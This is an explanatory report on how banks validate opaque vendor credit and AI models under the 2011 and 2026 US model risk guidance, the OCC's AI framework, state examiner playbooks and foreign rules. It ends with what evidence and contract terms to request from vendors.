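# Validating opaque third-party AI models under banking model risk rules

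## What validation means when the bank cannot see inside the model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, catch fraud, price securities and work out how much capital to hold. Model validation is the bank's independent work to establish whether a model performs as expected for its use and where its limits lie. This is harder when the bank has bought the model, because vendors often keep the code, data and method to themselves. The main US text on validation is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The guidance is not binding, and it replaced a longer 2011 text that explains the basic ideas more fully.

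A bank that makes used-car loans might buy a credit score to help it choose borrowers. The bank sends the vendor an applicant's name and other identifying details, and the vendor returns a number, such as 684. Nobody at the bank picked the variables behind that number. *Model Risk Management*, a 2021 OCC handbook for bank examiners that the agency has since withdrawn, described such scores as generic third-party models, which developers build on data pooled from many lenders. The handbook advised banks to understand how such a model works before buying it.

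The bank carries the loans and must explain to examiners why it lends at 684 and refuses at 640, while the vendor collects its fee whether or not borrowers repay. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), a bank that uses an outside firm has the same duty to operate safely and lawfully as if it did the work itself. The agencies proposed a replacement for that guidance in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) interprets the proposal as leaving banks liable for what their providers do in regulated banking activities.

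### Models, model risk and the three elements of validation

The 2026 guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The credit score is therefore a model, but a rule that rejects every applicant under 18 is not. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divided a model into an input part (data and assumptions), a processing part that turns the inputs into estimates, and a reporting part that puts the estimates into a form the business can use. The car lender sees little more than the number from the reporting part.

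Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. An error anywhere from the choice of sample to the computer code can make a model wrong. A bank can also misuse a sound model, for instance by using a score that the vendor designed for credit cards to decide how large a car loan to offer. The vendor can warn against such misuse but will rarely see it.

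How much the risk matters depends on how the bank uses the model. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies define a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure (how far its output affects business decisions), and they recommend closer oversight of more material models. The same scoring model can be minor at a bank that uses it to sort marketing letters but material at the car lender.

The agencies divided validation into the same three elements in 2011 and in 2026: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

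Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Suppose the vendor developed its score on people with ten years of credit card history, and many of the car lender's customers are recent immigrants with almost no credit history. A validator would ask whether the development sample included enough people like them, and whether there is good reason to think that late card payments predict late car payments. To answer these questions, the validator needs the developmental evidence, which is the developer's record of how it designed, built and tested the model. If the vendor does not share that record, the validator has little basis for answering either question. In 2026 the agencies accepted that, for some models, examining the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures, which estimate how a model arrives at its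 outputs, or benchmarking, which compares a model's outputs with those of another model or data source on the same cases.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still performs as conditions change. For example, the bank might start taking applications through dealers' websites and find that, over one quarter, the average score drops by 25 points and loan officers begin to overrule the score in one case out of five. The drop may only mean that different people are applying. The overrides deserve more attention because the Federal Reserve and OCC said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often indicated that the model needed revision. The bank can measure all of this without knowing the model's formula.

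Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the vendor's documents give a two-year default rate of 2% for scores between 680 and 699, and the bank made 1,000 loans in that band. It should have seen about 20 defaults. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone could account for a difference of perhaps nine either way. The bank counted 45, so the vendor's rate does not hold for its customers. The score may still rank applicants correctly, if borrowers in the band below defaulted more often and borrowers in the band above less often. The bank could then keep using the score to rank applicants, but if it set interest rates from the 2% figure, it would be charging too little. The 2011 guidance recommends a range of tests because some are better at checking rank order and others at checking absolute accuracy.

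The lender had to wait two years for that count, whereas a validator can examine conceptual soundness before the bank makes its first loan with the model. So secrecy hurts most when the bank is deciding whether to buy, unless the vendor agrees to score past applicants using the data available when they applied.

### Effective challenge

A careful count of defaults is useful only if someone acts on it. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. Under the 2026 guidance, the people doing this analysis need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. The corresponding terms in the 2011 guidance were competence, incentives and influence.

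Expertise includes knowledge of the business. A validator who does not know how car dealers steer their customers towards lenders may misread the drop in scores described above. Independence means that the validator has no stake in whether the model passes. People who use a model every day notice faults, but the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that users are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour. A sales team whose pay depends on loan volume, for example, has no reason to complain that a score is too generous. The 2011 guidance suggests assessing validators' standing by checking whether the bank has changed models, or how it uses them, because of their findings.

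Buying a model complicates each of these conditions. Much of the expertise sits with the vendor, who is not independent. The 2011 guidance describes a model's developer as an important source of information, but not one the bank can rely on as its only or objective source. A head of validation with enough standing can have the bank's own modellers re-estimate a formula, but cannot make a vendor with hundreds of other customers do the same. The bank can always change how it uses the model. It can raise the cut-off score, send applicants with short credit histories to a loan officer, cap the size of the loans, or stop using the score. This fits the 2011 guidance, under which banks should validate "their own use of vendor products".

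### What the vendor lets the validator see

*Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates such models for clients, lists the usual obstacles. Validators often cannot interview the developer or review the code, and the documentation, developmental evidence and data sets are often inadequate or missing.

Researchers who audit AI systems have terms for these gaps. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor can only send queries and observe the outputs, from white-box access, in which the auditor can also examine inner workings such as a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training). It uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the model's method, code, documentation, data and internal test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous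 Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also separates access to a model from information about it. This distinction matters to banks because a vendor may provide a long technical manual but never let the bank run a test case, or do the reverse.

Most arrangements between a bank and a vendor fall somewhere among four levels.

| What the validator has | Conceptual soundness | Ongoing monitoring | Outcomes analysis |
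|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Indirect signs at best | Yes, for scores, overrides and inputs the bank supplies | Yes, once outcomes are known |
| Outputs and documentation | In part, on the vendor's word | Yes, with the vendor's stated limits as a guide | Yes, with the vendor's stated results for comparison |
| Supervised inspection of code or data | Yes, for the parts the vendor opens | Yes, with a check of code against documents | Yes, with a check of the vendor's own tests |
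| Full access | Yes, as far as anyone can understand the model | Yes, including changes to the code | Yes, including fresh runs on past cases |

The bank can do outcomes analysis at every level of access, because it holds the repayment records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the weakest kind of access to a trained model, but also as the minimum an auditor should have, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

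Where a vendor withholds the code, the 2011 guidance points banks towards benchmarking and sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs in a controlled way to see how the output changes, so the bank must be able to submit altered inputs. This may be possible with a fraud model that works on transaction details from the bank, but it may not be with a credit score that the vendor computes from its own files, because the bank supplies only a name and cannot test how one fewer missed payment would change the score.

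Documentation lets the validator begin assessing conceptual soundness, but it is only the vendor's account. Supervised inspection is the first level of access at which the validator can check that account against the code or the data. Charnock and colleagues describe how to arrange it without revealing secrets. The model's owner can use an on-site document review room, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and permissions limited to what the job requires. It can also offer an interface that lets the evaluator run some internal analyses without receiving the model's parameters. They are writing about testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, where a leak could do far more damage than a leaked scorecard, so a credit score vendor would have trouble arguing that such precautions are too weak for its product. These arrangements do take staff time, and a small bank may lack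 the bargaining power to get them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A validation report needs to state both. A validator who worked only from outputs and one who read the code may both write "no material weaknesses found", but that finding covers much more of the model when the validator has read the code.

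### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be opaque to a bank in two ways. The bank may be unable to inspect the model's code, data or method, or it may inspect them and still not understand them.

A traditional scorecard adds up points, with more for a long record of on-time payments and fewer for a recent missed payment. It is opaque to the bank because the vendor keeps the table of points secret. With the table, a clerk could recompute any score by hand. A large neural network passes its inputs through a huge number of weights, and a bank that held every one of them could still be unable to say why the network turned down a particular applicant. In 2021, the OCC told examiners that some models are hard to explain because they are complex and others because the third party supplies limited documentation. The agency still counted "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced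 AI in a May 2026 report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

If a vendor keeps its model secret, a bank can sign a confidentiality agreement, ask for an inspection, or switch to a vendor who discloses more. These steps do not make a complex model easier to understand, and a bank gains little by obtaining the weights of a network it cannot interpret. To deal with complexity, the bank can use a simpler model, apply interpretability techniques and accept their limits, test more heavily from outside, or confine the model to uses where a wrong answer does little damage. The OCC similarly wrote in its handbook that how much explanation a bank needs depends on the use and its risk, and that for significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the bank should thoroughly understand how the model reached its conclusions.

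A frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that take and produce text, has both kinds of opacity. Banks usually use such a model through the vendor's interface, while the vendor keeps the weights and training data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to frontier systems is often limited to a black-box interface and depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. A bank that signs up as an ordinary customer can expect less access to the model's workings than specialist evaluators sometimes negotiate. The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes these models; the OCC (2026) has issued a separate framework on generative AI for its examiners.

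Vendors who will not open a model often offer evidence about how they run their business instead. A common example is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a service firm's controls over security and sometimes other matters. The car lender might learn from such a report that only authorised staff can alter the scoring code and that the vendor logs every change. The lender would still have to count defaults to find out whether borrowers scoring 684 repay more often than those scoring 640. Because evidence about a vendor's controls does not show how its model behaves, a validator has to establish which kind of evidence a document contains before deciding what it supports.

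## Which rules apply to a bought model, and how far they bind

Before asking the vendor for evidence, the car lender's validator has to decide whether the product counts as a model under the rules and how much validation it needs. In the United States, both decisions now start from the 2026 guidance, which is shorter and less demanding than the 2011 guidance and leaves out generative AI. The OCC and the state regulators have since published their own material on AI, and several foreign regulators ask more of a bank that buys its models.

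### Deciding whether the product is a model

Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes from 2011. The older definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, even if its inputs were entirely expert judgement. The 2026 definition covers only complex methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules.

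A bank may not know whether a product it buys is a model. Suppose the car lender buys an identity check that returns either "pass" or "refer". If the vendor's staff wrote a fixed list of rules (the address must match, the document must be in date), the check is not a model. If the vendor set its thresholds by fitting them to past fraud cases, the design relies on statistical theory, and the check may well be a model. Because the output looks the same either way, the bank has to ask the vendor how it arrived at the rules. "Our product is rules-based" is not a full answer, because that may describe only how the software runs.

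In a footnote to the guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies apply its principles to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces new content such as text, and agentic AI takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction, although the guidance defines neither term. The guidance therefore covers a fraud score computed from thousands of decision trees but not a language model that drafts letters. Some products contain both kinds of model. For example, a fraud service might calculate a score statistically and then use a language model to write up the alert for an investigator. It makes sense to validate the score under the guidance and assess the write-up separately, since a sound score can come with a misleading explanation.

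A bank that decides a product is not a model still has to consider what controls the product needs. Under the same footnote, the bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool or system the guidance does not cover.

Banks have also lost some older texts that helped with borderline cases. When the OCC issued the 2026 guidance, it withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 interagency statement on models used to detect money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the 2021 statement has no replacement. That statement had clarified how to categorise monitoring systems, when testing was duplicative and how much flexibility banks had to make rapid updates. A bank that buys a monitoring system must now answer these questions from the general definition and principles.

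### Deciding how much work it warrants

How much work a model warrants depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. A bank can measure exposure, for instance by portfolio size, but it has to use judgement to assess purpose. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks than in models with other purposes. Each bank decides how many tiers to use, because the guidance does not prescribe a number.

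Suppose the car lender has $8 billion in assets, including $3 billion in car loans, and buys three models:

- The credit score helps decide who gets those loans. Its exposure is large and its purpose is to manage credit risk, so it belongs in the top tier.
- A money-laundering monitor picks out transactions for investigators to review. No loan portfolio depends on it, but the bank relies on it to meet a legal duty. Under the guidance, either exposure or purpose can make a model material, so this one also belongs near the top.
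- A marketing model predicts which customers will reply to a letter. If it is wrong, the bank wastes postage. The bank can treat it as immaterial.

The agencies accept that a bank may manage the risk of an immaterial model just by identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. If the marketing department began using its model to choose who receives a pre-approved loan offer, the model would influence credit decisions and the bank would have to treat it as material.

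A bank can assess exposure and purpose without seeing inside the model, because both depend on how the bank uses it. Secrecy makes the other part of the assessment difficult. The agencies call this part inherent risk, and it reflects the model's complexity, assumptions, input quality and data limitations. A validator can't judge how critical the assumptions are without seeing them. The cautious approach is to rate an opaque model's inherent risk as high until the vendor supplies evidence for a lower rating. Otherwise, a vendor could get a lighter review by disclosing less.

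The agencies also want banks to consider risk across models that share assumptions, data or methods. The car lender might use the same credit score to approve loans, set interest rates and estimate losses. Reviewers who examine each use separately could find the score's weaknesses tolerable every time and miss that one vendor error would distort all three.

### The vendor passages of 2011 and 2026 compared

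Both texts have a passage on bought models. The agencies cut it from four paragraphs to two, and the main differences are as follows.

| Matter | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance, vendor section |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principle | Same principles as for in-house models, with a somewhat modified process | Principles still apply when the vendor withholds code, data or method |
| Choosing a vendor model | Have a proper selection process | No mention |
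| Developmental evidence | Require it from the vendor | Develop an understanding of conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance |
| Test results and known limits | Vendors should supply both | No mention |
| Vendor's own monitoring | Expect vendors to monitor, tell clients the results and update the model | No mention |
| Closed code | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | No mention |
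| Who validates | Banks validate their own use | Internal or outside parties validate the product |
| Customisation | Document and justify it | Document, justify and evaluate it |
| Monitoring and outcomes analysis | Carry out both, using the bank's own outcomes | Carry out both, to check accuracy, fitness for purpose and reliability |
| Loss of the vendor | Keep knowledge in-house and have a contingency plan | No mention |

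In 2011 the agencies told banks to "require" developmental evidence and described what vendors should provide, but their 2026 guidance covers only what the bank does. Under the older wording, a bank's buyers could tell a reluctant vendor that supervisors expected the bank to have the evidence. They can still ask for it, but they can no longer cite a sentence in the current model risk guidance that states this expectation.

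The bank needs the evidence as much as before, because the agencies still recommend understanding a model's design and development data, which would be hard without some account of both from the vendor. The new passage is more explicit in that it names conceptual soundness among the things a bank should understand about a vendor model, a term the old passage did not use.

Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations for vendor models "streamlined". Orrick reads the agencies as saying that the principles still apply when a bank cannot validate a third-party model. That goes a little further than the text, because the agencies do not describe a case in which validation is impossible. They acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but they call validation of vendor products an important element of model risk management.

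Some of the missing material appears elsewhere. The 2026 guidance still covers benchmarking in its general passage on conceptual soundness, and the 2023 guidance on third parties, while it remains in effect, includes advice on ending a vendor relationship. But the 2026 guidance contains no advice on sensitivity analysis of closed models and no expectation that vendors will disclose how their models perform at other clients. Banks may keep using the 2011 list as a working checklist, and for the car lender's credit score it remains more useful than the 2026 guidance.

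Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, reports that model risk professionals are relieved that the guidance ties effort more closely to risk, but that banks that depend heavily on third-party models are concerned about the rewritten vendor passage. Both reactions are reasonable. A bank with 300 models can put less effort into the trivial ones, but this helps little at a bank with few modellers of its own and a handful of important bought models, which has also lost the guidance's list of what to ask vendors for.

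The agencies also added some flexibility on timing. Validation generally comes before first use, but they accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limits, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as restricting use or monitoring more closely. For example, if a vendor offered a fraud model that protected against a new type of attack, the bank might use it on one payment channel while validation continued.

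### How far the guidance binds

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The car lender, with $8 billion, would normally fall outside it and use whatever internal practices suit its size. But the agencies left an exception for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, either from having many complex models or from activities outside traditional community banking. Charles River Associates also stress that the threshold is not absolute. A lender that makes nearly all its decisions with bought scores might fall under the exception. Even so, the OCC's bulletin repeats a 2025 statement that its model risk guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

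The agencies state that, for banks of any size, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is usually a written finding that a bank must correct something, so an examiner should not issue one just because the car lender did no benchmarking.

A footnote to that sentence preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls this a backstop. Suppose the car lender ignored the excess defaults it had counted, kept pricing loans from the vendor's 2% figure, and lost enough to threaten its capital. An examiner could object without relying on the guidance. The finding would concern the losses and the bank's failure to respond to them, and the missing validation work would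 be evidence of how they happened.

Supervisors have publicly penalised banks for poor work on models, but the best-known US case involved a trading-risk model that the bank had built itself. In September 2013 the OCC fined JPMorgan Chase's national bank $300 million after derivatives trades run from London lost more than $6 billion. The OCC's findings included inadequate development and implementation of models. The case does not show how severely a supervisor would treat a bank that had relied on a vendor's assurances. Most examination findings are confidential, so public orders are a poor guide to how often examiners object to the validation of bought models.

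The limits on criticism are in dispute. According to Davis Polk, the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas. Supporters of a higher bar for criticism want examiners to focus on serious financial risks instead of gaps in paperwork. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would tie both unsafe or unsound practices and formal findings largely to actual or likely material financial harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating criticism. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI makes possible.

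Much of this dispute is about when supervisors should act. If they wait for measurable harm, they will act late on a credit-scoring model, because defaults take a year or two to appear and a bank can make thousands of loans in the meantime. A standard that includes likely harm lets supervisors act earlier, but the examiner then has to show that harm is likely. For an opaque vendor model, that may require the same evidence the bank failed to obtain.

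### Two readings of the generative AI exclusion

The agencies' only stated reason for leaving generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance was that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC added in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Davis Polk therefore read the exclusion as temporary and expected later guidance to set out principles for these models. In November the OCC was still directing its examiners to the April guidance only for AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

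Some people see the exclusion as room to adopt a fast-moving technology. Rules for credit scores were written for models that stay the same between reviews and give the same answer to the same input. Language models often do neither, and a bank that had to meet every 2011 expectation before trying one on an internal task might never try it. Senior officials have shown some sympathy for this view. In *Bowman*, Campbell (2026) reported a July speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and emphasised innovation. The speech, reprinted in the bankers' newsletter Regulatory Dispatch (2026), introduced a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Bowman wanted the FSB to finish that work by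 the end of the year.

Others see a gap in the rules but argue that banks' general duties still apply. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that AI may be advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks must still address the risks. Patrick Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use to make sure these systems operate safely.

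The footnote supports Stanley's view, since the agencies still expect a bank's own practices to supply controls for what the guidance leaves out. Lending laws, including the duty to give rejected applicants reasons, also apply whatever technology a bank uses. A bank therefore cannot treat the exclusion as permission to skip testing, but it has no federal description of how much testing is enough. Depending on how cautious they are, banks may test too much or too little and still be able to say that they followed their own practices.

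That uncertainty creates financial risk for banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The percentage is so high partly because there must have been few such lawsuits in 2021, before most people had used the technology. The insurance gaps matter more to a bank, which may have to bear the loss itself if a bought model goes wrong.

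*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that some state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows an executive order of autumn 2026, after which the agency began using "super intelligence" for what it had called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance still covers other AI.

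The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports the agency's position that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The wording is permissive. A bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure, and a bank "may" document a system's purpose. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless recommends the framework to banks for insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank would be unwise to ignore it.

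The model risk component directly addresses the excluded models. As Morrison Foerster summarise it, certain model risk principles may be instructive for developing, using, validating and monitoring them. The scope, frequency and independence of that work can depend on the potential consequences, the rate of change, whether the system gives different answers to the same input, and how far the bank relies on third-party or continuously updated models. A bank using a frontier language model through a vendor's interface will usually have to consider at least the last three. The OCC therefore brings back part of the approach the agencies set aside in April, but only as an option for examiners to consider.

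Under other components, a bank may document a system before deployment and after any material change, recording its intended and excluded uses, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on materiality. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, which is important for a language model that usually answers well but occasionally invents a loan term. The OCC groups third-party and vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under assurance, the pillar that covers evidence that controls keep working.

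The OCC also suggests a different basis for tiering from the exposure and purpose that the agencies looked at in April. In November it wrote that a bank may classify uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank gives the AI, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

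Suppose the car lender buys access to a language model that answers loan officers' questions about the bank's lending policy. The officers can check its answers against the policy, so a light review may be enough. If the bank then lets the same model, unchanged, offer borrowers a payment holiday without an officer's approval, that use belongs in a higher tier because each error now reaches a customer and may bind the bank.

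A rules-based payment agent with no statistical theory behind it is not a model under the April guidance, but an examiner using the November framework could treat it as one of the riskiest systems in the bank. A bank that lists only its models may therefore miss it. It is safer to list every bought system that can make or carry out a decision.

### The state examiners' playbook

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, so it may be examined under both the state and federal approaches.

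PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) adds that the playbook covers generative AI systems, which are still outside the federal model risk guidance. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November the states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations for how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. These expectations also apply to nonbank financial firms. If the car lender has a state charter, it should expect its state examiner to ask about its language model, and it will need records to support its answers. Being small protects a bank less here than under the federal guidance, since most state-supervised banks are small.

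### Rules in other countries

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has kept much of the approach that the US agencies cut. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The authority expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor model has been validated to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the model, and monitor performance using its own outcomes. A model that produces text is easier to bring within the UK principles because their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates.

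In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and covers models from outside suppliers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. The regulator scales its expectations to the institution's size and the model's risk, but it has not set an asset threshold comparable to the $30 billion in the US guidance.

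In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management, which cover generative AI and AI agents and propose a twelve-month transition. Its December 2024 paper on practice at banks described what it called compensatory testing, in which banks tested a vendor's model more heavily on their own data when the vendor disclosed too little about it. This is close to the 2011 US advice on closed code, but Singapore also applies the idea to generative AI.

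The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the vendor. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation and give its customers instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limits. The bank must follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, so until then a bank has to get the information by contract.

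Capital rules are the strictest on secrecy. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets banks with approved internal rating systems use them to calculate how much capital they need. Under its standard, a vendor's claim that its technology is proprietary does not exempt a bank from documentation or any other requirement for such systems. The vendor and the bank are both responsible for satisfying the supervisor. In the euro area, the European Central Bank explains how it applies the capital rules in its guide to internal models. It revised the guide in July 2025 to add a section on machine learning. It expects a bank that uses outside suppliers to keep enough knowledge in-house to understand and challenge the model. These rules apply only to models that feed the capital calculation, so they do not cover a bought score that a bank uses solely to approve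 loans.

These foreign rules do not bind a car lender that operates only in the United States, but they can help it get documentation from a vendor. A vendor that sells the same score to a British bank has probably already answered questions about its data, assumptions and validation, and one that plans to keep selling credit scores in the EU will have to write instructions for customers there. The lender can ask for copies, and a vendor that has already prepared such documents for another customer will find it harder to argue that it cannot prepare them.

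## Getting evidence about the model from its vendor

The car lender has the most influence over its vendor before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Afterwards, the vendor has little reason to answer questions unless the contract obliges it to. The validator should therefore write its requests for evidence before the purchase, and the bank's purchasing staff should make the answers a condition of the deal.

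Financial firms often rely on the vendor's assurances instead. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers accounted for 39% of AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, picked by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

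Only about 100 regulated firms completed the whole survey, and they assessed themselves, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so a few large institutions can shift the percentages considerably. People may overrate their knowledge of a system they built, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 24% and 77%.

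### What to ask for before signing

The validator should first establish what the vendor built the model to predict, for which people and over what period. Suppose the car lender's score predicts whether someone will fall 90 days behind on any credit account within two years. The bank's use is then close to the design but not identical, because people often keep paying for the car they drive to work after they stop paying a credit card. If a vendor won't provide this information, the bank has nothing to validate the model against and should not buy it.

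The validator next needs three facts about the model's design, which are the type of method, the categories of input and how the model treats missing information. The validator can usually manage without the code. These facts help the validator judge whether the inputs are plausible causes or signs of default, and whether any of them could create legal problems. If the vendor offers only a phrase such as "advanced machine learning", the bank can test the model more heavily from outside and use the score as only one of several factors in deciding applications.

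Data sources and dates show whether the vendor's evidence applies to the bank's customers. Moorthy, in *Vendor Model Validation*, works through the case of a lender that bought a model to predict defaults on commercial equipment loans. The model used companies' financial ratios and had a separate formula for each of seven industry groups. The employee responsible for the model at the lender compared the lender's portfolio with the vendor's data and found some differences:

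- "Other industries" made up 12% of the portfolio but 1% of the vendor's data.
- Companies in the smallest sales band made up 58% of the portfolio but 79% of the vendor's data.

That employee judged neither difference important, partly because each industry had its own formula. The validators agreed, but asked for more tests and for default rates by company size, which the vendor had not supplied. They could have pressed harder, because a separate formula helps only if the vendor had enough defaults to fit it. If the vendor had used 20,000 companies with a default rate of 2%, the formula for "other industries" would have been fitted to about four defaults.

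The validators in Moorthy's case also asked for the vendor's own validation report. They learned from it that the vendor had built the model in 2008 on data from 2002 to 2006, before the financial crisis, and had not changed it since. The model had predicted too few defaults in 2011 and 2012. A bank that can't get the dates, or gets dates like these, should add a buffer to the predicted default rates. The car lender could set its interest rates as if 3% of borrowers in a band would default when the vendor's figure is 2%, and remove the buffer once its own results support the lower figure.

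The validator should ask the vendor for test results on cases that the vendor did not use to build the model, broken down by type of borrower, with the number of defaults in each group. An overall accuracy figure is not enough. A vendor might advertise that its model is "95% accurate", but if 3% of borrowers default, a model that predicts that nobody will default is 97% accurate. The validator can use the detailed results to judge how well the model ranked borrowers outside the bank, and the bank can later compare its own results with them. If the vendor refuses to provide them, the bank can ask it to score the bank's own past applicants. If the vendor refuses that as well, the bank should not use the model for credit decisions.

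Vendors are least forthcoming about their models' known limits, since a list of weaknesses does not help a sale. In Moorthy's case, the lender received neither the model's assumptions nor a description of when it might fail, and the validators told the business to negotiate for both. Validators use a vendor's list of limits to decide where to test first and which uses to forbid. If the vendor does not provide one, the bank has to draw up its own and restrict the model's use more tightly.

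### What to put in the contract

In WatersTechnology's *Coming Soon*, Jon Hill, who headed market and operational risk model validation at Morgan Stanley, advises banks to avoid having to validate vendor models if possible, and otherwise to require the vendor by contract to document an independent validation. The bank should also secure terms that let it do its own validation work.

| Contract term | What it lets the validator conclude | If the vendor refuses |
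|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes, with a version number on each output | Whether the model in use is the one the bank approved | Rerun a fixed set of cases every month, and do not let the model decide alone |
| Test access | How outputs respond to cases the bank chooses | Start with a small volume of loans and wait for outcomes |
| Performance reports | Whether a fall in accuracy affects other clients too | Review the bank's own results more often and keep a larger buffer |
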